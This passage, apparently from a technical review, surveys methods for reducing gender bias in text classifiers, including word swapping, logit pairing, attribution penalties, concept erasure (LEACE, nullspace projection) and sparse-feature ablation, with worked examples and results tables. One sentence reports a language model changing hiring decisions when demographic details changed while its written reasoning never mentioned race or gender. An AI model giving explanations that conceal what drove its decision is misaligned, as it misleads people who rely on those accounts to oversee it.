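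*It's All in the Name* swaps first names as well. It uses US Social Security records to pair female and male names that are similarly common and similarly specific to one gender. It also replaces about half of the texts with swapped versions instead of adding copies, to keep the word statistics of the collection natural. Another option is to replace every name with a placeholder. Tokpo and Calders (2023), in *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation*, object that texts in use still contain names associated with gender.

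They also found that a widely used dictionary turned one woman's "Bachelor and Masters of Accountancy" into "Spinster and Mistresses of Accountancy". The dictionary lacked "herself", so another biography described a man called Anthony "teaching herself" to program. A classifier trained on a swapped copy labelled "accountant" can learn to treat "spinster" as evidence for accountancy. Some swaps are grammatical but make no sense. *Fairness and Bias in Multimodal AI* repeats an example from earlier work in which a man has hot flashes caused by menopause.

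To repair these errors, Tokpo and Calders use one language model to find words that don't fit their context, a second to replace them, and a third to discard texts whose apparent gender has not changed. They then train a generator on the repaired pairs. They measured naturalness by perplexity, which is lower for text that a language model can predict more easily. The original biographies scored 56.6. The generator's versions scored 59.7, barely better than the 59.8 for dictionary swaps that included names, while dictionary swaps without names scored 72.8.

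Longer word lists help only up to a point. In *Fairness for Text Classification Tasks with Identity Information Data Augmentation Methods*, Wadhwa, Bhambhani and colleagues (2022) used word embeddings to find more pairs of identity terms, and improved swap-test results on two classification tasks. But a gender-correlated word such as "romance" has no counterpart to swap in, and a statistical search for such words would also find legitimate cues such as "computer".

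### Logit pairing on toxic comments

Garg and colleagues compared using a placeholder, augmentation and logit pairing on toxicity classifiers. They trained convolutional neural networks, which look for short patterns of words, on 160,000 labelled Wikipedia comments and averaged ten runs of each method. They used 35 identity terms in training, held others back for testing, and measured fairness on comments from another forum, where identity terms were more common.

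The word-swap gap below is the average change in the predicted probability of toxicity when one identity term replaces another in a short non-toxic comment. The last two columns compare error rates between comments that mention different groups.

| Method | Word-swap gap, training terms | Word-swap gap, other terms | False-positive-rate gap | True-positive-rate gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.140 | 0.091 | 0.084 | 0.082 |
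| Placeholder | 0.000 | 0.090 | 0.039 | 0.114 |
| Augmentation | 0.127 | 0.087 | 0.065 | 0.083 |
| Pairing, λ = 0.05 | 0.071 | 0.078 | 0.058 | 0.078 |
| Pairing, λ = 1 | 0.007 | 0.084 | 0.039 | 0.104 |
| Pairing, λ = 5 | 0.002 | 0.076 | 0.041 | 0.112 |

Strong pairing nearly eliminated dependence on the training terms but reduced the gap for other terms by only about a sixth. Augmentation had little effect on real comments, and it increased the word-swap gap on simple artificial non-toxic sentences from 0.180 to 0.226. No method noticeably changed how well the classifiers ranked toxic comments above non-toxic ones overall.

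The placeholder and strong pairing roughly halved the gap in false positive rates but widened the gap in true positive rates. Weak pairing, with λ = 0.05, slightly narrowed both gaps and halved the word-swap gap for the training terms. Such mixed results are possible because a swap test does not use the correct labels.

Part of the loss came from comments that are toxic because of the group they mention. With λ = 5, the classifier trained with pairing missed 83 toxic comments that the ordinary classifier caught. One of the researchers judged that 27 of these had a swapped version that should get a different label. Only the classifier trained with pairing got another 20 comments right, and none of those had such a swapped version.

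Garg and colleagues tried to protect such cases by applying the penalty only to non-toxic comments, but with λ = 1, the word-swap gap on toxic comments still fell from 0.241 to 0.029. This happened because the network had learned similar embeddings for all the identity terms and so treated them alike in all comments. In biographies, pairing could similarly stop a classifier from using "women's health" and "men's health" to distinguish gynaecologists from urologists.

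Pairing and the placeholder both make identity terms interchangeable, but the classifier can give those terms very different weights under the two methods. With the placeholder, it gave "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight" the same 61% probability of being toxic. With pairing at λ = 5, it gave both 14%. With augmentation, it gave them 82% and 11%, respectively. The placeholder took on an association with toxicity from the terms it replaced, whereas pairing left the identity terms with little such association.

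### Penalising the attribution of listed words

An attribution penalty also uses a word list, but it doesn't need a counterpart for each word. Training minimises

L = L_task + α L_debias

L_task is the usual loss, L_debias is the average size of the attributions of the listed words, and α sets the strength of the penalty. One way to calculate an attribution is occlusion, which masks words and measures how much the prediction changes. If masking "Mrs", "Anna" and "her" in the example sentence raises the probability of "surgeon" from 55% to 69%, the penalty is 0.14α. Other versions use the slope of the score or the network's attention weights, which determine how much each word contributes to the representation of the others.

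Wang and colleagues tested such penalties in their 2025 study of hate-speech detection. They examined racial, gender and religious bias in five language models, using two collections of online comments. The aim was to find out whether attributions could detect biased predictions, select the fairest model, and reduce bias when used in training. The researchers trained BERT and RoBERTa on up to 8,000 comments for each type of bias, and gave three larger models instructions instead of training them. They measured bias by swapping the group mentioned in each comment and by comparing error rates between groups.

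Within one model, some attributions were good at detecting biased predictions. On comments about race, their correlation with the effect of swapping the group reached 0.66 for BERT with occlusion, but was only 0.21 with KernelSHAP. The best correlation for the larger model Qwen3-4B was 0.32. The strongest methods also worked for gender, including in a further test on 1,000 tweets about women or men. Two other tests, of human auditors and of language models acting as judges, covered only race.

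The poor results described earlier for choosing between models held for gender too, and attributions often took more computation than a swap test. No measure predicted which models would have the smallest group gaps. Even ranking the models by their gaps on validation comments did no better than chance, which suggests that the gap figures for individual models are noisy.

Adding attribution penalties during training reduced bias, but not on every measure. The penalties consistently reduced the difference between gender groups in the share of toxic comments that the models missed, and considerably reduced the difference in accuracy. One gradient-based penalty also raised overall accuracy and reduced the effect of swapping gender. That effect was small even without the penalty. In BERT, swapping gender changed the prediction by an average of 0.66 percentage points, compared with 3.17 for swapping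 race.

The researchers chose α by balancing accuracy against fairness on validation data. They suggest this is why their results were better than those of an earlier study, which tuned the penalty for accuracy alone.

Wang and colleagues penalised attributions only on "he", "his", "him", "she" and "her", but measured fairness with 222 words for each gender. The results were almost as good as when they penalised the full list. Penalising a few pronouns may therefore also reduce the influence of words such as "mother", but the test doesn't show that it does so for words such as "romance".

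The study also included augmentation, with these results for BERT on one of the collections:

| | Gender, ordinary | Gender, augmented | Race, ordinary | Race, augmented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 88.1% | 86.7% | 78.4% | 76.8% |
| Average effect of swapping the group (points) | 0.66 | 0.50 | 3.17 | 0.50 |
| False-positive-rate gap (points) | 0.03 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 5.88 |
| True-positive-rate gap (points) | 11.98 | 7.57 | 10.04 | 18.45 |

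For race, augmentation removed most of the dependence on the swapped words but nearly doubled the gap in true positive rates. For gender, it narrowed that gap but widened the gap in false positive rates. Even if some of these differences are noise, lower dependence did not ensure more equal error rates.

Combining augmentation with an attribution penalty reduced the average effect of swapping gender to 0.001 points, compared with 0.49 for augmentation alone and 0.55 for the penalty alone. Wang and colleagues don't report the combined method's accuracy, which matters because a classifier that gives every comment the same score would also have no swap effect. A penalty led to that kind of failure in *FAIR_XAI*, where Chiang, Brennan and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to detect depression from interviews and penalised inputs that were both influential and correlated with a sensitive attribute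 such as gender. At both penalty strengths they tried, every classifier predicted "not depressed" for everyone, which made the classifiers useless despite 69.6% accuracy and a true-positive-rate gap of zero.

### Swapping pronouns in pretraining documents

Researchers can also edit the text a language model first learns from, before anyone trains it as a classifier. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) did this with the 1-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of the open model OLMo 2. They returned to a saved early stage of training and changed pronouns in the next batch of documents. They then repeated that part of the training three times with the edited documents and, for comparison, three times with the originals.

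The researchers measured occupational bias with WinoBias, a set of 783 sentence pairs. One pair consists of "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design" and the same sentence with "he" instead of "she". The model must identify whom the pronoun refers to, and bias is the difference in accuracy between pronouns that match the occupation's majority gender and those that do not. The researchers selected pairs where the model was right only when the pronoun matched the stereotype.

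In documents that mentioned the occupations in these pairs, they changed every pronoun of the stereotypical gender to the other gender, whether or not it referred to the person with that occupation. For the smaller model, correcting a bias towards men changed 12.1% of the documents but only 0.6% of the tokens (words or parts of words). Bias fell in both models, for both male-dominated and female-dominated occupations. It fell more in the smaller model, which had been more biased. This supports the findings of an earlier experiment by Biderman and colleagues, who swapped pronouns late in training.

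The experiment shows that pronouns in pretraining text contribute to the bias but are not its only cause, since some bias remained. The selected sets had only 18 to 91 sentence pairs each, and the edits covered only a short stretch of early training. The edits also replaced one gender with the other instead of balancing the two, so a model trained on enough edited text might learn the opposite stereotype. The researchers did not train the models to classify biographies, so the effect on an occupation classifier's use of "she" remains untested.

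## Removing gender from a model's internal representation

Researchers can also leave the text unchanged and remove gender from the classifier's internal representation of it. In a neural text classifier, an encoder computes this representation from a biography, and a final linear layer uses it to score each occupation. Concept erasure edits the representation before it reaches the final layer, so that gender is harder to predict from it. Researchers need gender labels to work out the edit, but not to apply it to new biographies.

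### Iterative nullspace projection

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, train a linear classifier to predict gender from the representation and then delete whatever that classifier used. A linear classifier with weights w responds only to the part of a representation x that lies along w. Subtracting that part gives

x′ = x − [(w · x) / (w · w)] w

Suppose a representation has two numbers and w is (−1, 2). For a biography at (1, 3), w · x and w · w are both 5, so x′ = (1, 3) − (−1, 2) = (2, 1), and w · x′ = −2 + 2 = 0. The projection moves every biography onto the line where this product is zero, called the "nullspace" of w, so the gender classifier gives them all the same score.

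A new classifier can often still predict gender from another direction, so the method repeats these steps, as in amnesic probing, until no linear classifier does better than always guessing the more common gender. The researchers then freeze the encoder and retrain the final layer on what remains.

Repeating the projection can destroy useful information. In an invented set of 20 biographies, each represented by two numbers, h₁ is 1 for surgeons and 0 for everyone else, while h₂ is 1 for women and 0 for men. Two of the ten women and eight of the ten men are surgeons. The first gender classifier uses h₂, so the first projection deletes h₂. But h₁ still predicts gender, because guessing that surgeons are men and everyone else is a woman is right 80% of the time. A second round therefore deletes h₁ as well, which removes the information needed to identify surgeons.

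For biographies, Ravfogel and colleagues trained each gender classifier on people from a single, randomly chosen occupation. Among surgeons, h₁ is always 1 and can't help predict gender, so this version of the method would stop after deleting h₂.

### Erasure in a single step

*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that a single projection hid gender in word embeddings from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of projection did, and disturbed the other relationships between words less. The single projection removes the direction that runs from the men's average representation to the women's.

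*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proved that a linear model can predict gender with a lower average loss than a constant guess if and only if the average representation differs between women and men. The result covers all convex losses, including the usual one for logistic regression.

Their method, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), makes the averages equal while changing the representations as little as possible, measured by average squared distance. The formula is

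r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the average representation. W rescales the data so that all directions have equal variance and are uncorrelated, P keeps only the part that varies with gender, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. With two genders, this reduces to

r(x) = x − s(x)δ

where δ is the women's average minus the men's. The number s(x) is a least-squares estimate of gender from x, centred on zero and scaled so that it averages 1 higher for women than for men.

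In the 20 biographies, the average is (0.2, 1) for women and (0.8, 0) for men, so δ = (−0.6, 1). Since h₂ matches gender exactly, s is 0.5 for every woman and −0.5 for every man.

| | Number | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female surgeon | 2 | (1, 1) | (1.3, 0.5) |
| Other woman | 8 | (0, 1) | (0.3, 0.5) |
| Male surgeon | 8 | (1, 0) | (0.7, 0.5) |
| Other man | 2 | (0, 0) | (−0.3, 0.5) |

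Both averages are now (0.5, 0.5), and a threshold of 0.5 on the first number still identifies every surgeon. That threshold labels 20% of the women and 80% of the men as surgeons, so equal averages do not guarantee equal decisions.

The first number now also depends on gender. If h₂ comes from the pronouns, changing "she" to "he" lowers the first number by 0.6. As under a demographic-parity constraint, feminine wording has to raise the number somewhat because fewer of the women are surgeons. Erasing gender from a representation can therefore increase a classifier's dependence on gendered words.

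### Results on biographies

Both teams tested their methods on the 28 occupations in Bias in Bios without fine-tuning the encoder. Nullspace projection used 100 rounds for word lists, 150 for word embeddings and 300 for BERT.

| Representation | Method | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | RMS gap before (points) | RMS gap after (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | Nullspace projection | 78.2% | 80.1% | 20.3 | 12.4 |
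| Word embeddings | Nullspace projection | 78.1% | 73.0% | 18.4 | 8.9 |
| BERT | Nullspace projection | 80.9% | 75.2% | 18.4 | 9.5 |
| BERT | LEACE, original final layer | 79.3% | 77.3% | 19.8 | 8.4 |
| BERT | LEACE, retrained final layer | 79.3% | 78.1% | 19.8 | 15.8 |

Retraining the final layer after LEACE undid about two thirds of the reduction in the gap. The new layer could probably use gender information that remained within each occupation. Nullspace projection kept its smaller gap after retraining, perhaps because it had searched within occupations and deleted many more directions. However, it reduced accuracy more than LEACE did.

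In the word-list classifier, projecting the input has the same effect as changing the weights, so Ravfogel and colleagues could measure directly how much each word's coefficient changed. The coefficients of gender-associated words changed 1.23 times as much as the average word's. On average across occupations, "ms.", "mr.", "his" and "her" moved furthest in the ranking of words by weight, though some other words that moved a long way had no obvious connection with gender. The method therefore changed how the classifier used explicit gender markers, but these figures don't show whether their coefficients moved towards zero.

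### Gender that remains within an occupation

He, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that the problem in the 20 biographies is general. If a two-valued label, such as surgeon or not, is associated with gender, a representation can hide gender from linear classifiers both overall and within each value of the label only if it also loses all linear information about the label.

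In the example, a score a₁h₁ + a₂h₂ has the same average over all women as over all men only if a₂ = 0.6a₁, and the same average over female surgeons as over male surgeons only if a₂ = 0. Both conditions hold only if a₁ and a₂ are both zero, and then the score cannot identify surgeons.

He and colleagues propose a version of LEACE that equalises the averages within each label. In the example, it would delete h₂ and keep h₁, so the classifier would ignore gender. Women and men would still have different average scores, but only because they hold different jobs. Choosing between the two versions resembles choosing between demographic parity and equalized odds.

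Their experiments used images rather than biographies. In chest X-rays, ordinary LEACE left chest tubes detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. The new version recovered most of the diagnostic accuracy that LEACE had lost and hid the tubes about as well.

### Nonlinear traces of gender

A nonlinear model can sometimes recover gender from a representation even when its average is the same for men and women. If one number in the representation is −1 for half the women, 1 for the other half and 0 for every man, both groups average 0, but the number's square is 1 for every woman and 0 for every man. In Ravfogel and colleagues' experiment on word embeddings, a linear classifier's accuracy at distinguishing masculine and feminine words fell from 100% to 49.3% after 35 rounds of projection, but a small neural network still reached 85.0%. The remaining gender information matters most when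 researchers edit an early layer, because the later layers are nonlinear and could use it.

Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, used nonlinear probes to test how well gender could be predicted from a model's representations of biographies. After they applied the best earlier erasure method they tried, a probe still predicted gender 8 points better than guessing with an ordinary BERT model, and 14 points better with one fine-tuned on occupations. Their own method, Obliviator, trains a series of small networks to reduce linear and nonlinear statistical dependence on gender while preserving information about occupation. After Obliviator, the probes did no better than guessing.

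Obliviator reduced accuracy noticeably for BERT and GPT-2 but only mildly for DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model when the method could use occupation labels. Akbari and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between accuracy and removing gender reflects what a particular model has learned, and not necessarily a real-world link between gender and occupation. That can be only partly true for these biographies, because predictions from a representation with no trace of gender must satisfy demographic parity, which would force at least six errors in the set of 20.

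*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) shows that removing more gender information can make a representation much less useful for predicting occupation. With 200 dimensions kept, gender could be predicted with 56.8% accuracy and occupation with 68.5%. Keeping only 50 lowered gender accuracy by 2.8 points, to 54.0%, and occupation accuracy by 14.3 points, to 54.2%.

### Losing information about the occupation

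The more closely gender and occupation coincide, the more likely erasure is to remove information about both. Ravfogel and colleagues tested a similar overlap by erasing dialect from a classifier that predicted the sentiment of tweets. When dialect and sentiment were not associated, erasure reduced accuracy only from 76% to 75%. When 80% of the positive tweets were in African American English and 80% of the negative ones in Standard American English, erasure reduced the gap in true positive rates between dialects from 45 points to 15, but also reduced accuracy from 84% to 67%. Part of the lost accuracy had come from the classifier using dialect as a shortcut, since accuracy without erasure rose with the imbalance.

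Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, tried to limit this loss with SPLICE, a method that removes the same directions as LEACE but leaves the covariance between the representation and the occupation unchanged. They also proved that all projections that remove the same directions, including SPLICE and LEACE, lead to identical predictions if researchers retrain the final layer without a penalty on its weights. This is because the retrained weights can compensate for any stretching or shrinking of what remains.

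An L2 penalty discourages the larger weights a classifier would need to compensate for shrunken directions, so it helps to keep the useful directions large. Holstege and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to recognise professors, varied how strongly gender and profession were associated in the training data, and tested on biographies where the two were unrelated. The stronger the association in training, the more SPLICE outperformed LEACE, both overall and in the worst-performing combination of gender and profession.

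### Switching off sparse features

If every professor in the training data is a man and every nurse is a woman, gender labels and occupation labels are identical, and erasing one erases the other. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, handled this case with human judgement instead of labels. They trained a classifier on representations from Pythia-70M, a very small language model, using only biographies of male professors and female nurses.

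To find out what the classifier relied on, they used sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a representation as a sum:

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε

Each v is a fixed direction, called a feature, and each f is the strength of that feature in the current text. The term b is the same for every text, and ε is the part the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Training keeps ε small while penalising nonzero strengths, so only a few of the many thousands of features are active at once. This sparsity makes the features easier to interpret than individual neurons, which often respond to several unrelated things.

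Marks and colleagues estimated how much setting each feature to zero would change the classifier's performance, and found 67 features that mattered. They read passages in which each feature was active and judged 55 of the features irrelevant to the profession, including some that promoted feminine language in women's biographies. They set those 55 to zero and, as an optional last step, retrained the classifier on the same skewed biographies.

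The test data had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. "Agreement with gender" is how often the classifier labelled a woman "nurse" or a man "professor", whatever their real job.

| Classifier | Accuracy | Agreement with gender | Accuracy in worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features off | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
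| 55 features off, retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

An agreement of 87.4% means that the original classifier labelled women "nurse" about 75 percentage points more often than men, although equal shares of women and men were nurses. Switching off the features reduced this difference to 8 points. Retraining then reduced it to 4, whereas retraining after LEACE restored much of the gap. The repaired classifier was almost as good as one trained on balanced data, even though it was trained on no examples of female professors or male nurses.

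The test covers only two very different occupations. The method also relies on people to decide which features are relevant, which is easy for "she" but harder for caring language, which is common in women's biographies but also describes nursing. The autoencoders left 1% to 15% of the variation in the representations unexplained, and nobody can inspect that part for gender.

Two later papers also removed gender from a model's internal representation. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) used autoencoders specialised in the subject matter and raised accuracy in classifying professions by a further 1.7%. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) obtained similar results on three larger language models, with fewer features and much less computing time.

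### Language models that screen applicants

Large language models can screen job applicants without task-specific training, and they often treat women and men differently. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) compared 13 models on résumés. Ten significantly favoured women, by 0.18 to 5.80 percentage points, and two showed no significant gap. The other, the old GPT-3.5-turbo, favoured men by 1.92 points.

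Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, compared telling a model to ignore race and gender with removing the race and gender directions from its internal representation. In a swap test, they took real résumés from people in information technology, changed only the details that signalled race and gender, such as names and pronouns, and asked models whether to interview the applicant.

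Instructions against bias worked well with simple prompts. Adding a company's name, location and description of its culture, or telling the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates, produced gaps of up to 12 points in favour of Black and female applicants. The models' explanations did not reveal the bias. For 63 résumés, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the demographic details changed, but its written reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

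To find the gender direction, Karvonen and Marks averaged each layer's activations over artificial examples about women and about men. They took the difference, divided each entry by its standard deviation and scaled the result to length 1. If u is this direction and b is the midpoint between the two groups' average positions along it, the edit changes each activation v to

v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

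If the averages along u are 3 for women and 1 for men, the edit sets every activation's value along u to 2. It does this at every word and in every layer, and does the same for race. Setting the value to zero instead badly damaged the Gemma-3 models. Because of the division by standard deviations, the groups' full averages may still differ after the edit, so it lacks LEACE's guarantee.

The edit nevertheless reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every test on four open models, and usually to below 1 point. The results for gender and race followed the same pattern, though the original gaps for gender were generally smaller. Removing the race direction, which came from examples with explicit signals, also reduced bias when the only clue to race was membership in a historically Black college's alumni group. Karvonen and Marks did not run a similar test with gender-correlated words.

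They measured the cost with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and with the share of applicants that each model accepted in the realistic setting:

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
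| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance rates mainly to correcting bias, but this cannot explain all of the 13.5-point rise for Gemma-3 12B. Closing a 12-point gap by raising the acceptance rate of the disadvantaged half of applicants adds only 6 points to the overall rate, so closing gaps of that size for both race and gender would add at most 12. The edit probably also made this model more likely to accept applicants regardless of group.

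Editing a direction found in one setting may not reduce bias in another. In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) located the representation of race in models that made university admissions decisions, then applied the edit from that setting to hiring. This reduced their measure of bias from 7.28 to 2.67 on a Gemma model but had no meaningful effect on LLaMA 3.2. They concluded that developers will probably need to tailor the edit to each kind of decision.

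## The methods compared on biographies with word-count and embedding classifiers

Few of the studies described so far compared fairness methods by how they change a classifier's response to feminine and masculine wording. Cheng, De-Arteaga, Mackey and Kalai compared six methods this way on the Bias in Bios data. They released the study in 2021 and published the final version in *Data Mining and Knowledge Discovery* in 2023.

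Earlier workplace research had found that women's careers suffer when people see stereotypically feminine traits as a poor fit for a male-dominated job. The team wanted to know whether a classifier with equal results across groups could repeat this pattern among women. In one example, men in a male-dominated occupation are less likely to present themselves as family-oriented. A biased classifier is then more likely to recognise the women in that occupation who also leave their families out of their biographies.

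They measured social norm bias with r_c, calculated across the women in each occupation, and its summary score ρ. A high ρ means the classifier tends to favour women who fit the norms of whichever gender dominates their occupation.

### Results for word lists and embeddings

The researchers deleted names, pronouns and titles such as "mrs" and "dr", then trained a yes-or-no logistic regression for each occupation. In the table, "group thresholds" means post-processing, and "reweighting" is the variant that makes women and men count equally within each occupation. The last column uses gender-norm scorers trained only on task-irrelevant words.

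| Input | Method | Accuracy | RMS gap (points) | ρ | ρ, task-irrelevant words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | Group thresholds | 95% | 0 | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Word list | Reweighting | 92% | 7.8 | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| Word list | Separate classifiers | 96% | 10 | 0.78 | 0.26 |
| Word list | Covariance penalty (CoCL) | 95% | 7.4 | 0.74 | 0.46 |
| Word list | Adversarial | 98% | 14 | 0.41 | 0.04 |
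| Embeddings | Group thresholds | 97% | 0 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Embeddings | Separate classifiers | 94% | 6.0 | 0.82 | 0.43 |
| Embeddings | Reweighting | 94% | 6.1 | 0.77 | 0.32 |
| Embeddings | Reductions | 88% | 3.5 | 0.59 | 0.06 |
| Embeddings | Adversarial | 97% | 15 | 0.55 | 0.13 |

The researchers also tried the reductions approach on word lists, but it improved neither the gap nor ρ.

Methods with a smaller gap did not always have a lower ρ. With embeddings, group thresholds removed the gap but had the highest ρ. The reductions approach and adversarial training had similar values of ρ, but the gap was about four times as large after adversarial training. Cheng and Mackey conclude that in-processing methods reduce social norm bias the most. That is true only of the reductions approach and adversarial training, since the covariance penalty and separate classifiers are also in-processing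 methods and hardly lowered ρ.

The study has no results for classifiers without a fairness method. The rows for group thresholds can serve as a baseline for ρ, because thresholds cannot change ρ. The gap has no such baseline, so the study does not show how much each method narrowed it, or whether adversarial training widened it. As a rough guide, Romanov and colleagues' one-layer network had a gap of 11.1 points on biographies without names and pronouns.

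Cheng and Mackey find the low ρ after adversarial training unsurprising, because the method directly weakens the association between predictions and gender. The large RMS gap is harder to interpret, because it is the same whether the classifier recognises too few female surgeons or too few male ones. If adversarial training raised the scores of feminine biographies too much, it could have created a gap in the opposite direction.

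The differences between methods look larger when only task-irrelevant words are included. For word lists, separate classifiers lowered ρ from 0.80 to 0.78 on the main measure, but from 0.52 to 0.26 on this one. Some of the remaining association may therefore come from words that are useful for recognising the occupation. But with 28 occupations, a correlation below about 0.37 can't be distinguished from zero, so the lower figures in this column are weak evidence of which method is best.

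### Why group thresholds leave the order unchanged

Let s(x) be the ordinary classifier's surgeon score for biography x, and let t be the threshold for women. Post-processing labels a woman a surgeon if s(x) ≥ t. The correlation r_c depends only on how the gender-norm score G(x) and s(x) rank the female surgeons. Neither score depends on t, so r_c is the same for every threshold. The same is true for every occupation, and the shares of women come from the data, so ρ cannot change either.

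The result also holds if a method replaces the women's scores s(x) with T(s(x)), where T is any strictly increasing function, since the women keep their ranks. The method can use a different function for men, because r_c does not depend on how women rank against men.

Some post-processing methods choose at random between two thresholds. For example, the women's threshold might be 0.4 in 30% of cases and 0.6 in the rest. A woman with a score of 0.3 is then never labelled a surgeon, one with 0.5 is 30% of the time, and one with 0.7 always is. Women with different scores can have the same chance of being labelled a surgeon, but a higher score never reduces that chance. Fairlearn's guide to its algorithms, *Mitigation*, therefore describes its threshold method as a "monotone transformation" of the classifier's prediction.

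Group thresholds therefore have a high ρ because they preserve the original classifier's bias, not because they add to it. They can still help women whose biographies read as feminine, because the order no longer affects who is recognised when the threshold is low enough.

The order matters more when recruiters see a ranked list. Cheng and Mackey note that LinkedIn, whose service affects more than 600 million users, adjusts its candidate rankings to reflect the make-up of the wider pool. If such a system fills the places for women with the highest-scoring women, it keeps any advantage the scores give to masculine wording.

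The proof covers decisions about one occupation at a time. If a classifier chooses among several occupations and a method adjusts all of its scores together, the method can change how women rank against each other for an occupation, which changing that occupation's threshold cannot do. Suppose one woman has probabilities of 0.50 for surgeon and 0.50 for professor, and another has 0.48 for surgeon and 0.52 for nurse. If the method halves women's nurse scores and rescales each person's probabilities to add up to 1, the second woman's surgeon probability rises to 0.65, above the first woman's 0.50.

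### What the accuracy figures mean

Each classifier predicts only whether a biography belongs to one occupation, so an accuracy of 97% is less impressive than it sounds. Across the 28 occupations, the correct answer is "no" in 27 of 28 cases, and a classifier that always predicted "no" would be right 96.4% of the time. Six of the ten results in the table are below 96.4%, and only the adversarial classifiers and the embedding classifiers with group thresholds are clearly above it.

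 The remaining result, for separate classifiers on word lists, is about level with it.

Such a classifier would be useless, so a lower accuracy can be worth accepting to find more of the surgeons. But the 88% for the reductions approach is very low. It means that 12% of the classifier's answers are wrong, when only 3.6% of the biographies are of surgeons. Even if the classifier found every surgeon, fewer than a quarter of the people it labelled as surgeons would be surgeons. A classifier that labels so many people as surgeons may find nearly all the surgeons of both genders, which by itself would make the gap small.

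The figure is also lower than the method should allow. A classifier that always answers "no" exactly satisfies demographic parity, equalized odds and equal true positive rates. The reductions approach searches for the most accurate classifier that meets its constraint, so under any of these three it should be at least as accurate as always answering "no", at least on the training data. Something else in the setup must have favoured "yes", perhaps extra weight on the rare positive examples. The fairness constraint alone therefore doesn't explain the nine-point difference in accuracy between reductions and group thresholds.

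### The missing details of the reductions run

Cheng and Mackey do not state which fairness constraint they used for the reductions approach, and *Are You Man Enough?*, an earlier workshop version of the study, does not state it either. Fairlearn offers several constraints for yes-or-no decisions, including demographic parity, equalized odds, equal true positive rates, equal false positive rates and equal error rates.

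The choice of constraint affects how to interpret the fall in ρ from 0.85 to 0.59. A constraint on true positive rates would target the reported gap directly. Demographic parity can make a surgeon classifier give higher scores to biographies with feminine wording, as the threshold rule showed. This would raise r_c in male-dominated occupations, and giving higher scores for masculine wording would lower it in female-dominated ones. Both changes reduce ρ, even if the classifier depends more on gendered words than before.

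The study also does not explain how the researchers ranked biographies with this method. If they used the probabilities from the method's mixture of classifiers as scores, many biographies would have tied.

Ties alone can move r_c closer to zero. In the example with five surgeons, r_c was −0.8. If we replace their scores with yes-or-no decisions at a threshold of 0.5, four of the women tie and r_c becomes −0.35, although the classifier has not changed. The size of this effect depends on how many biographies tie in each occupation, so ties could also change the order of the occupations and lower ρ. Some of the improvement attributed to the reductions approach could come from ties.

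### BERT

The researchers tested only three methods with BERT because the reductions approach would have taken too much computation. BERT classified each biography into one of the 28 occupations, so its accuracy is not comparable with the figures above.

| Method | Accuracy | RMS gap (points) | ρ | ρ, task-irrelevant words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group thresholds | 85% | 0 | 0.46 | −0.04 |
| Reweighting | 84% | 11 | 0.46 | 0.08 |
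| Separate classifiers | 85% | 22 | 0.48 | −0.05 |

The methods had almost the same ρ, but their gaps ranged from 0 to 22 points. Cheng and Mackey write that post-processing has the strongest association with gender norms, but with BERT, the association was slightly stronger for separate classifiers. With task-irrelevant words, all three values were close to zero.

BERT's ρ is much lower than that of the simpler classifiers even with group thresholds, which suggests that BERT had less social norm bias to begin with. The workshop version gives reason to doubt this. It uses the covariance between r_c and the share of women instead of ρ, and computes r_c from the sizes of the scores rather than their ranks. Unlike ρ, the covariance shrinks if every r_c shrinks.

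| Input | Method | Covariance | ρ in the final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | Group thresholds | 0.023 | 0.80 |
| Word list | Covariance penalty (CoCL) | 0.021 | 0.74 |
| Word list | Separate classifiers | 0.014 | 0.78 |
| Embeddings | Group thresholds | 0.046 | 0.85 |
| Embeddings | Separate classifiers | 0.040 | 0.82 |
| Embeddings | Reductions | 0.022 | 0.59 |
| BERT | Group thresholds | 0.021 | 0.46 |
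| BERT | Separate classifiers | 0.021 | 0.48 |

By this measure, BERT was about as biased as the word-list classifier. This could happen if BERT's r_c values varied more between occupations but followed the share of women less closely. The embedding classifier had twice the covariance of the word-list classifier, although their ρ values were similar.

Separate classifiers also look better when judged by covariance. With word lists, they reduced it by 39%, while ρ barely moved. They probably weakened the association in many occupations without much changing the order of the occupations, and ρ depends only on that order. For embeddings, the reductions approach roughly halved the covariance, so it improved on both measures. However, ties between scores could have lowered both.

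### Which gendered words carried weight

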